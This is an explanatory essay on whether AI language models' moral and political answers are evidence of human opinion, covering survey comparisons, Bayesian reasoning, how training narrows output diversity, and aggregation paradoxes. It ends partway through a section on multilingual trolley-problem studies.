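# Whether the moral and philosophical views of AI models are evidence about human opinion

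## What it would mean for a model's view to be evidence of what people think

AI language models learn to produce text from a very large body of human writing. When people ask them moral and philosophical questions, the models usually answer, often with a definite view. Because the models learn from what people have written, such a view might summarize what people think, or what better-informed people think. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have tested parts of this idea, mainly by comparing models' answers with survey responses.

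A simple case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked models from five companies whether you should pull the lever. All five said that pulling it is permissible. GPT-5.5 rated its confidence 5 out of 5 and cited the principle of choosing "the option that minimizes overall loss of life". Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence 3.

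A reader might conclude that most people approve of pulling the lever, that experts in ethics do, that most of those who have written about the case do, or that pulling the lever is permissible. These are different claims, and the exchange does not show which of them, if any, it supports.

There are direct figures for what most people think about the trolley problem. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses through a public website. Averaged over the countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the figure represents the website's visitors better than it represents people in general. The models' verdict roughly agrees with the majority response, but it is a weaker claim, because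 it was that pulling the lever is *permissible*, while the website asked what a bystander *should* do.

Models and people agree less when the details change. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it, and average support in the same web sample fell to 51%. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* tested both versions in 2025. Seven models endorsed pulling the lever and one declined to choose, while six rejected pushing the man, one declined and one endorsed it. Inferring human opinion from the models' majority would have given the right answer on the lever, but on the footbridge it would have suggested clear opposition when the website's visitors were about evenly split.

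"What people think" is too loose to test until someone names the people, and even who counts as an expert on a moral question is disputed. "Human opinion" here therefore means the distribution of views in a named population, such as US adults or professional philosophers. Writers are a different group from either. Most people never publish anything about the trolley problem, while a philosopher with ten articles on it appears in the written record ten times.

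### Own voice, prediction and persona

The form of the request matters as much as the population. Madur gave the models no character to play and asked for their verdict. A model's response to a request for its own view is an *own-voice answer*. If someone asks the model what share of US adults would approve of pulling the lever, or what the average person would say, the response is a *prediction answer*. If someone tells it to answer as a 62-year-old retired nurse who lives in Ohio and goes to church, the response is a *persona answer*. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes how researchers collect persona answers. They instruct the model to stay unbiased and reflect the person's attributes, give it a description of the person and a multiple-choice question, and record the option it picks. Doing this with many profiles produces something like a survey.

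The same model can give quite different answers depending on which of these questions it gets. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models stories in which someone witnesses a crime. The stories varied in how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the offender, from stranger to family member. On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time to both "Is it right to report it?" and "Do you report it?". They answered yes to "Do people report it?" only around half the time, and less often when the offender was closer to the witness.

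The paper treats this gap as an inconsistency in the models, which seems too strong. Plenty of people believe they ought to report a brother but would not do it, so a model that answered all three questions accurately would show a gap too. The experiment also leaves out whether people *think* it right to report, which matters most here. The models' predictions are only about what people would do. To check them, the researchers had four annotators go through 80 of the scenarios, but the annotators judged whether each case should be reported, not whether people would report it.

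Each kind of answer needs its own test. Own-voice answers have to follow the majority of a population over many questions. A prediction answer is easier to check, because one can compare the stated percentage with a poll. Persona answers have to match the spread of views in the group they represent, including minority views, and a set of them can get the majority right while missing the spread entirely.

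A model that passes one test may fail another. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for cases where a model can describe a group's distribution of opinion but does not reproduce it when generating individual answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern in most general-purpose models across nine tasks. Models built for behavioural science tended to show the reverse. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at reproducing human distributions and last at describing them.

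Some studies use prompts that are hard to categorize. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), a persona prompt gives the model the identity of a survey participant and asks how that person would answer. The simpler prompt tells the model to "predict an answer to the given survey items" without saying whose answer to predict, so the output could be an own-voice answer or a guess about a typical respondent.

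### Where the answers come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, outlines the stages of building a model. Developers first gather and filter an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model then learns to predict the next piece of that text in *pretraining*, which takes weeks or months and produces a *base model*.

A base model has no obvious voice of its own. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference, without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each character wants and believes. A base model can do this for a great many speakers, real and fictional. Given the trolley case, it might continue the text as a student essay, an argument on a forum or a list of more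 exam questions.

*Post-training* turns this into the assistant that people use. Developers use human or AI ratings of the model's answers, along with rules they have written, to make helpful and accurate responses more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues argue that users then deal mainly with one character, "the Assistant", whose traits post-training has refined, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out a related hypothesis, that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than from any single one. If something like this is right, the voice in which the assistant gives its own views is not that of a writer picked at random from the training text, and post-training can change which views it expresses.

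The answers also depend on *temperature*, a setting chosen when the model is asked, which controls how much chance enters each answer. At zero, the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time. Madur used zero for three of the five models and the companies' default settings for the other two, and asked every model about each of 100 scenarios three times, both with and without extended reasoning. The yes-or-no verdict varied on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios in every set-up.

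### When an answer counts as evidence

The word "evidence" has a standard definition in probability theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) lays out. An observation E is evidence for a hypothesis H if E is more probable when H is true than when H is false. The strength of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*:

P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

To update, one takes the odds of H before the observation and multiplies them by this ratio.

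Suppose a model's answer to a question is A with probability 0.8 when most people in some population hold view A, and with probability 0.6 when most do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. Someone who began with even odds that most people hold A ends with odds of 4 to 3 after seeing the model answer A, which is a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. The answer is therefore weak evidence of what people think. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 0.8 alone that the model is right about people four times in five.

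This imaginary model would endorse A with probability 0.6 even if most people did not hold A, so an endorsement is only weak evidence that they do. A rejection would be more informative. Its probability is 0.2 if most people hold A and 0.4 if they do not, a ratio of one half, which lowers the even chance that most people hold A to about 33%.

In the extreme case, a model would be equally likely to state a view whatever people thought. OpenAI publishes written rules for its models, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Suppose a model that follows this rule answers a question about abortion by setting out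 both sides. If it would do so with probability 0.95 whether the public is split evenly or 80 to 20, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the answer is no evidence of how the public divides, however many times the question is asked.

The same goes for firm views. If a developer's rules make a model condemn cruelty to animals whatever the public thinks, the model will agree with most people, but its agreement won't be evidence of what they think. But if the developer chose the rule because the public favours it, the model is more likely to state the view in a world where most people hold it, and the ratio is above 1 again. The definition depends only on how the probabilities compare, so a model's view can be evidence of public opinion even if the model didn't learn it from the public.

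To estimate two probabilities like the 0.8 and 0.6 in the example, a researcher needs many questions that pollsters have already asked. The researcher sorts them by whether the majority said yes or no, then counts how often the model says yes in each group. A single conversation is not enough, and neither is repeating one question. If a model says A in 80 of 100 tries, this doesn't show that 80% of people hold A, and it isn't an estimate of the 0.8 in the example. Applying the estimates to a question no one has polled assumes that it resembles the polled ones. That is a real weakness, because a model's answer would be most useful where there are no polls.

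"Most people hold A" also covers everything from a bare majority of 51% to near-unanimity. The likelihood ratio can compare any two hypotheses, such as "95% approve" and "55% approve" in the trolley case. If a model's answer would almost always be yes in both situations, the ratio for a yes is close to 1. The answer may then help to show which side has the majority but be useless for estimating the size of that majority.

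Finally, what counts as evidence depends on what one already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the probabilities in this account belong to a person with certain background information. Yes answers from five models may be some evidence of what people think for someone who has never seen a survey on trolley cases, but someone who has read Awad and colleagues' survey of website visitors learns almost nothing more about those visitors from the models' answers.

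### Belief and truth

"Most people think that pulling the lever is permissible" and "pulling the lever is permissible" are separate hypotheses, and a model's answer can have a different likelihood ratio for each. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a probability problem about a prize behind one of three doors, switching doors doubles the chance of winning, but most people get the puzzle wrong when they first see it. A model that reliably solves such puzzles gives good evidence about the right answer, but its answer would badly mislead anyone who took it for the answer most people give.

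Evidence that most people hold a view is also evidence that the view is true if majorities tend to be right on that kind of question, but it is much weaker evidence of truth than of opinion. In the earlier example, the model's answer raised the probability that most people hold A from 50% to 57%. If A is true with probability 0.6 when most people hold it and 0.4 when they do not, and the model's answer bears on the truth of A only through what it indicates about people, then the probability that A is true rises from 50% to (4/7 × 0.6) + (3/7 × 0.4), or about 51%. Philosophers disagree about whether majorities are even this reliable on moral questions, and no study of language models can settle that.

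People's approval of a model's answer presents the same difficulty. In a study reported by Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution, arguing that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right and wrong answers. Even if they do, the study measured which advice the raters preferred. That is information about the raters' opinions, and it bears on whether the advice was correct only to the extent that raters like these can tell.

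The distinction also affects how to interpret memorised answers. Madur warns that the standard trolley cases are almost certainly in the training text of all five models, which may have learned the textbook verdict without reasoning their way to it. Five models repeating one textbook add nothing to its reasons for thinking that pulling the lever is or isn't permissible, but memorisation doesn't make their answers worse evidence of the verdict found in textbooks.

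## Why training does not produce an average or a consensus

A model can learn a textbook's answer to the trolley problem from its training text. A stronger claim is that it learns everybody's answer and condenses them into one. To tell whether training does this, we need to define precisely what could count as a summary of many views.

If 70 of 100 people think pulling the lever is permissible and 30 think it is wrong, the *majority* view is that it is permissible. A *mixture* would be a source that answers "permissible" 70% of the time and "wrong" 30% of the time, so each answer would be a view some people hold, and the split would show only over many answers. There is no *consensus*, if that means a view nearly everyone accepts. A *mean* requires turning the views into numbers, for instance by asking people to rate how wrong it is to pull the lever on a scale from 0 to 10. If 70 people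 say 0 and 30 say 10, the mean is 3, a rating nobody gave.

A single answer can match the majority, the mean or the consensus, but only many answers together can match the mixture of views. The answer "there are good arguments on both sides" may match none of these, because it describes the debate and nobody in this group of 100 holds it as a view.

### The people who write

Suppose again that 70 of 100 people hold view A and 30 hold view B. If everyone writes the same amount, 70% of the text favours A. If each B-holder writes five times as much as each A-holder, the A-holders produce 70 units of text and the B-holders produce 150, so 68% of the text favours B even though most people hold A. The text would split evenly if each B-holder wrote a little over 2.3 times as much as each A-holder.

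We can't work out what share of people hold a view from the share of text that favours it unless we know how much each side writes. If 68% of the text favours B, then 68% of people hold B if everybody writes equally, 30% if each B-holder writes five times as much as each other person, and about 18% if they write ten times as much. The factor of five is invented, and the real one would surely depend on the topic. For instance, few people write that cruelty to animals is bad, because few readers need to be told.

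Developers also change how much each source counts when they gather and filter the text. If their filter removes a forum, its posts add nothing to the training data, however many people wrote them.

Language models now also write some of the text that later models train on, and a sentence that a model wrote counts as much in training as one that a person believed. Hodel and West (2025) tested an extreme case in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* by retraining two very small models, OPT-125M and GPT-2, for ten rounds on text that such models had written. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but then its predictions of human-written text deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four models that trained on separate shares of their pooled output did better. Developers of current models mix in a great deal of human text,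 which slows the decline, so the experiment shows how models could deteriorate but gives little evidence of how fast.

### What pretraining rewards

Suppose the training text were a fair sample of people after all. Pretraining still wouldn't teach the model a headcount.

In pretraining, the model sees a stretch of text x and gives a probability to each possible continuation y. Write p(y|x) for how often y follows x in the training text, and q(y|x) for the model's probability. The model's average penalty, the *cross-entropy*, is

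−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x)

where the sum runs over all continuations. This equals the entropy of p, which the model cannot change, plus the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between p and q, a measure of mismatch that is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Suppose the words "Pulling the lever is" are followed by "permissible" 60% of the time in the text and by "wrong" 40% of the time. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67, using natural logarithms. If it gives the more common continuation a probability of 90%, the penalty rises to 0.98, and at 99% it rises to 1.85. So training at this stage pushes the model towards the mixture in the text and away from always giving the majority view.

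But the mixture differs for each context. Suppose two thirds of the passages about the lever come from seminar essays, where the verdict is "permissible" 80% of the time, and one third come from sermons, where it is "permissible" 20% of the time. The overall rate is then 60%. A model that can distinguish an essay from a sermon by the preceding lines lowers its penalty by giving "permissible" a probability of 80% in the essay and 20% in the sermon. It will give 60% only where nothing in the context indicates who is writing, and most contexts contain some clue.

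*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) shows that a short hint can greatly change what a base model writes. The researchers had base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced a wide range of comparisons, from a rubber band to a worm. With the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the same model compared time to a river in 87% of its completions. Two other base models given that opening, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. The opening changed the apparent speaker but not the text the models had been trained on.

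Fortier and colleagues also report a preliminary finding that how often a comparison appears in the training text does not by itself predict which comparison a model will converge on. This is to be expected if context matters this much. It may also be because a real model only approximates the theoretical optimum.

### What raters reward

Post-training usually includes a stage that rewards the kind of answer raters like. Developers fit a *reward* r(x,y) to the raters' choices, then adjust the model to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. Write π_ref for the starting model's probabilities, the *reference*, and π for the new ones. The quantity to maximise is

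(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of straying. The optimum has a simple form, which we can find by defining

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r, the quantity to maximise becomes

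β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*. This stage therefore multiplies the reference odds between two answers by exp(difference in reward/β).

When raters disagree, how much of their disagreement the AI model reproduces depends on β, an engineering setting. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of raters' choices, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, those odds are 1.5, and training multiplies the AI model's odds of giving A by 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 1, a model that began with even odds ends up giving A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 58 and the model gives A 98% of the time.

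The multiplier can also reverse the balance of views learned from the text. If the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, but 60% of raters prefer B, then with β at 0.1 the trained model gives A less than 3% of the time. Raters are also picking the better answer rather than voting on the moral question, and someone may well prefer a clear defence of a view they reject to a muddled defence of their own. Whatever the raters' reasons, OpinionQA, a 2023 comparison with US polls, found that base models and post-trained models resembled different groups of Americans.

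Raters may also simply like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, work out what follows if they do. They write the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

leaving out a noise term. Here r_true is how good the answer really is for the task, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity, for which the reference probability stands in. Substituting this into the optimum turns the familiarity term into an extra power of π_ref:

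π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and cancels. This leaves the reference raised to a power above one, which widens any lead an answer already had.

| Split in the reference | Power 3 | Power 6 | Likeliest answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 53/47 | 56/44 | 100/0 |
| 60/40 | 77/23 | 92/8 | 100/0 |
| 90/10 | 99.9/0.1 | almost 100/0 | 100/0 |

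The last column shows the result at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature has the same kind of effect as the familiarity bias, since a temperature of one third raises the probability of each possible next piece of text to the power 3. A user can therefore further sharpen a split that post-training has already sharpened.

To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more probable text more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. I trust the sign of this estimate more than its size. The researchers measured probability per piece of text, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so inserting 0.57 would not give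 the power for a real model. The bias also favors familiar wording, which is different from popular opinion, so it might not hurt an unusual view much if the prose is ordinary.

The two distortions can compound. In the writing example, 30% of people held B but 68% of the text favoured it. At power 3, the model gives B 91% of the time.

### Rules about contested questions

Developers also write down how a model should handle moral disagreement, and train it accordingly. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to respond to moral questions with context and a range of perspectives. If a user asked outright for a view, the model could politely decline or give one while making clear that it wasn't definitive. But on questions such as whether genocide is ever justified, the model was to say plainly that one position is stronger. OpenAI revised the document again in October 2026.

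Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on every side of a dispute and mostly keep their politics to themselves. It says that by default Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. The constitution also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

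The formula for the optimum shows how easily such a rule can dominate a model's answers. Suppose the reference model sets out both sides of the abortion debate 10% of the time and takes a side otherwise. If the rule gives a balanced answer a reward advantage of 0.5 and β is 0.1, the odds of a balanced answer rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. The model then gives a balanced answer 94% of the time, even though neither the text nor the public has become more balanced.

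Developers also have to decide which questions count as contested. They usually include abortion but not genocide. They apparently don't see much need for reticence on the trolley problem, since all five models in Madur's study gave a verdict. If developers go by what the public regards as settled, a model's firm answer is some evidence of public opinion, but that evidence depends on the judgement of a few employees.

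### How much narrowing researchers have found

The derivations show which way each stage of training can shift a model's answers, but it takes experiments to find out how far they shift. *Narrowing* here means that a model's answers vary less than those of the people it is compared with, but most experiments compare models with earlier versions of themselves or with each other.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 copies of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. In the "Think" line, which reasons step by step before answering, the first stage of post-training removed 62% of the base model's variety. In the "Instruct" line, which answers directly, the first stage removed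 38%, and a later stage that trained on ranked pairs of answers removed another 23%. The Think line ended with 38% of the original variety and the Instruct line with 34%. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

The first stage involves no raters and no reward. The model learns to imitate example answers, using the same cross-entropy objective as in pretraining. For the Think line, the examples came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think line lost 78% of the base model's variety, a loss that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to relying on those two models.

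On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so losing it did no harm. Nobody can separate mistakes from other answers in that way on a contested moral question. The Think model's answers on PRISM also still contradicted one another fairly often, and the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real plurality of positions or incoherence.

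Other models show a similar decline. Zhang and colleagues measured variety in poems by Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after training on ranked pairs.

Fortier and colleagues think the narrowing is already present in the base model and that post-training only brings it out. They trained a base model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model didn't use the sandwich and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The sandwich appeared only after they repeated that example five to seven times. Karouzos and colleagues stress the choice of examples instead, but the two accounts seem compatible to me. A base model's answers already narrow when an assistant appears to be speaking. Post-training makes the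 assistant the permanent speaker, and the examples influence how narrow its answers are.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can vary either less or more than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors.

#### Which views gain and lose

Most of this work is about how varied the answers are, not which ones disappear. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which policy proposals disappear. They asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best or most promising answer to the climate crisis, in 64 phrasings with 50 repetitions each, and sorted the proposals into 48 topics.

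On climate, mentions of renewable energy increased the most. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned it were about 45 times those for a small base model, an increase that would take a topic from 10% of answers to 83%. Alternative economic systems, social and political change, and nuclear power were all mentioned less often. On poverty and homelessness, the odds of a mention rose about 27-fold for universal basic income and fell about 22-fold for reform of landlordship. Four newer fast models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, mostly continued the pattern on climate but mentioned nuclear power much more often.

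That is a change of emphasis on current political questions, and it happened after the models had trained on most of their human text. Peter and colleagues used base models as their point of comparison. Base models don't measure public opinion, so the comparison doesn't show whether the change moved the later models towards the public or away from it.

#### Similarity between models

If different models independently gave similar answers, that might look like a consensus emerging from the shared text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They measured similarity with software that converts each answer to a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists align, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between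 different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

These similarity scores are high partly because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did, so some convergence remains, but much less than one would conclude from the raw scores.

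Schaeffer and colleagues note that the original study never collected human answers. In their own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and perhaps 80% of them would make it too. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) recounts a study of a different kind of task that did compare people with models. Wenger and Kenett gave both groups standard creativity tests, and the models' responses resembled one another considerably more than the people's did.

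In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on 25 measures of content, wording and style. Between 2024 and 2026, each model repeated itself more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models, and different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly between models. The models still said broadly similar things, and the growing differences were largely in details and phrasing.

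#### What survives underneath

Post-training doesn't seem to erase the mixture completely. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, they kept answering California or Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list states with a probability for each, the averaged probabilities came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text. Those frequencies reflect how much people write about a state, which may not match how many people live there.

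### Majorities that nobody holds

Imagine that all these distortions were gone, and that a model gave the majority view of some population on every question. We might expect its answers to add up to the outlook of a typical member. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) why they might not, using a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. Here is a version with three people:

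| | Fish can feel pain | Killing any animal that can feel pain for food is wrong | Killing fish for food is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, since Ben doesn't mind killing animals that feel pain and Cara doesn't think fish feel pain. But the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, which is a contradictory set of views that no one in the group holds.

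List and Pettit then proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No method of combining people's yes-or-no judgements on connected questions like these can guarantee a complete and consistent result if it must work for every combination of individually consistent judgements and treat all people alike and all questions alike.

A model that answers the three questions in separate conversations, giving the most likely answer each time, could give the answers in the bottom row. In a single conversation, its earlier answers become part of the context. After saying yes to both premises, it would probably say yes to the conclusion, because people who write both premises tend to write the conclusion too. Its answers would then be consistent and match Ann's, even though the other two outvote her on fish. A pure mixture would also avoid inconsistency, by sounding like Ann in one conversation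 and like Ben or Cara in the next.

A model could therefore correctly indicate the majority view on each separate question and still be a poor guide to anyone's moral outlook.

### When nearly everyone agrees

These examples all assume substantial disagreement. When nearly everyone agrees, majority, mixture and consensus all give the same answer. Suppose 98 of 100 people hold A. Even if the two dissenters each write five times as much as anyone else, 91% of the text favours A, and at power 3 the model gives A 99.9% of the time. The raters almost certainly also hold A, and a developer's rules are unlikely to call for balance.

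The discursive dilemma also disappears. If 98% of people accept each of two premises, at least 96% accept both, and they will also accept the conclusion if they are consistent.

If people who hold view B each write R times as much as people who hold view A, most of the text still favours A as long as more than roughly R/(1+R) of people hold it. That is 83% of people when R is 5, and 91% when R is 10. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to kill someone for fun, so most of the text would favour the opposite view only if the few who disagree wrote vastly more per person than everyone else. On questions like that, there is a good case that models have absorbed ordinary morality.

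A model's consistency doesn't show that people agree. A model that gives the same verdict 99 times in 100 may have learned from text that nearly all agrees, or it may have learned from text that splits 60 to 40 and then been trained in a way that strengthened its preference for one answer. In the footbridge case, for example, most models rejected pushing the man, although people were about evenly split.

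## Models' own answers compared with opinion polls

Pollsters have already put thousands of questions to large samples of people. Where people disagree, researchers can put the same questions to a model and measure how far its answers are from theirs. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using a dataset they named OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of US adults, on subjects from abortion to automation, along with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

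The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. They gave each model a question and a list of lettered options without assigning it a role, so the answers were in the model's own voice. They recorded the probability the model gave to each letter as the next piece of text, rather than having it write an answer. They then excluded the option of refusing and scaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model gave A a probability of 30%, they treated it like a population in which 30% of people had picked A.

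### Measuring the distance

The options in a poll usually have an order, so if people answer "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest amount of movement between options needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option counts as 0.1, and moving them by two options counts as 0.2.

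Suppose a poll asks how much people worry about gun violence, and 40% say "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all". A model always answers "a great deal". To match the model, 30% of people would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, so the distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. The largest possible distance with four options is 3. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the distance to that maximum, which here is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model's overall score is its average over all the questions.

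| Model's answers to the gun question | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same split as the people | 0 | 1 |
| 25% on each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always "a great deal" | 1 | 0.67 |
| Always "not at all" | 2 | 0.33 |

This measure rewards a model for reproducing the spread of opinion, so a model that always gives the most popular answer scores worse than one that spreads its answers evenly across the options. But someone who treats a model's single answer, given as its own view, as a sign of what most people think only needs that answer to match the most popular one, and a model can do this on every question and still score poorly.

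### How the models compared with Americans

On this scale, most of the models matched the US public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

Post-training made the answers of OpenAI's models match opinion polls less closely. The table gives scores for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, the most recent post-trained model in the study.

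| Group of US adults | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group, including liberals, though its similarity to liberals fell the least. The result doesn't show that post-training moved models towards liberal and wealthy Americans, although people often cite it as showing this. AI21's post-trained model kept much the same profile as the base models, so post-training doesn't automatically change the profile.

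Much of the drop occurred because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. On one question, it approved of Joe Biden with more than 99% probability, though no large group of Americans approved of him at that rate. Santurkar and colleagues then compared its answers with the most common answer in each political group instead of the full spread, and found that the model's answers converged on the usual views of liberals and moderates. The model was therefore a better guide to what most liberals thought than its score suggests, but its answers didn't show how many liberals disagreed.

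All nine models' answers poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including people aged 65 and over, the widowed, and those who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's raters for an earlier model included almost nobody over 65. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base models were trained without raters and matched the same groups poorly.

No model sided with one group on every topic. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall but were closest to conservatives on religion. When told to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, most models moved somewhat closer to that group's opinions. The improvement was similar for every group, so the groups that the models had matched worst mostly remained the worst matched.

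### Beyond the United States

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of a post-trained Anthropic model with those of people in different countries. The 2,556 questions, called GlobalOpinionQA, came from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of values in many countries. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. The model's training text was mostly English, and its human raters were mainly North American.

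Tests of other models from that period gave similar results. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists a 2023 study that drew 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with surveys in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay.

A model's answers can differ widely even from those of the country they match best. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. Anthropic's model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Treating the model's answer as the general view would have been badly wrong about Russia and would have missed a large minority of Americans. On another question, about 31% of both Americans and Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer less than 1% of the time and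 mostly said that it depends on the situation, which is the kind of answer developers train assistants to give.

Durmus and colleagues also asked the model to predict how people from particular countries, such as Russia, would respond. When answering as a Russian, the model called sex outside marriage unacceptable 74% of the time, more than twice the share of Russians who do. They also varied the amount of training on human ratings and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on which countries the model resembled. This fits with the OpinionQA results, where base models already resembled some groups more than others before any training on human ratings.

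#### Moral dilemmas in 107 languages

Most of those questions are about politics and society. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) compared models' moral choices with those of people in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million judgements from around the world. Participants decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers wrote 460 such dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models with the options in both orders.

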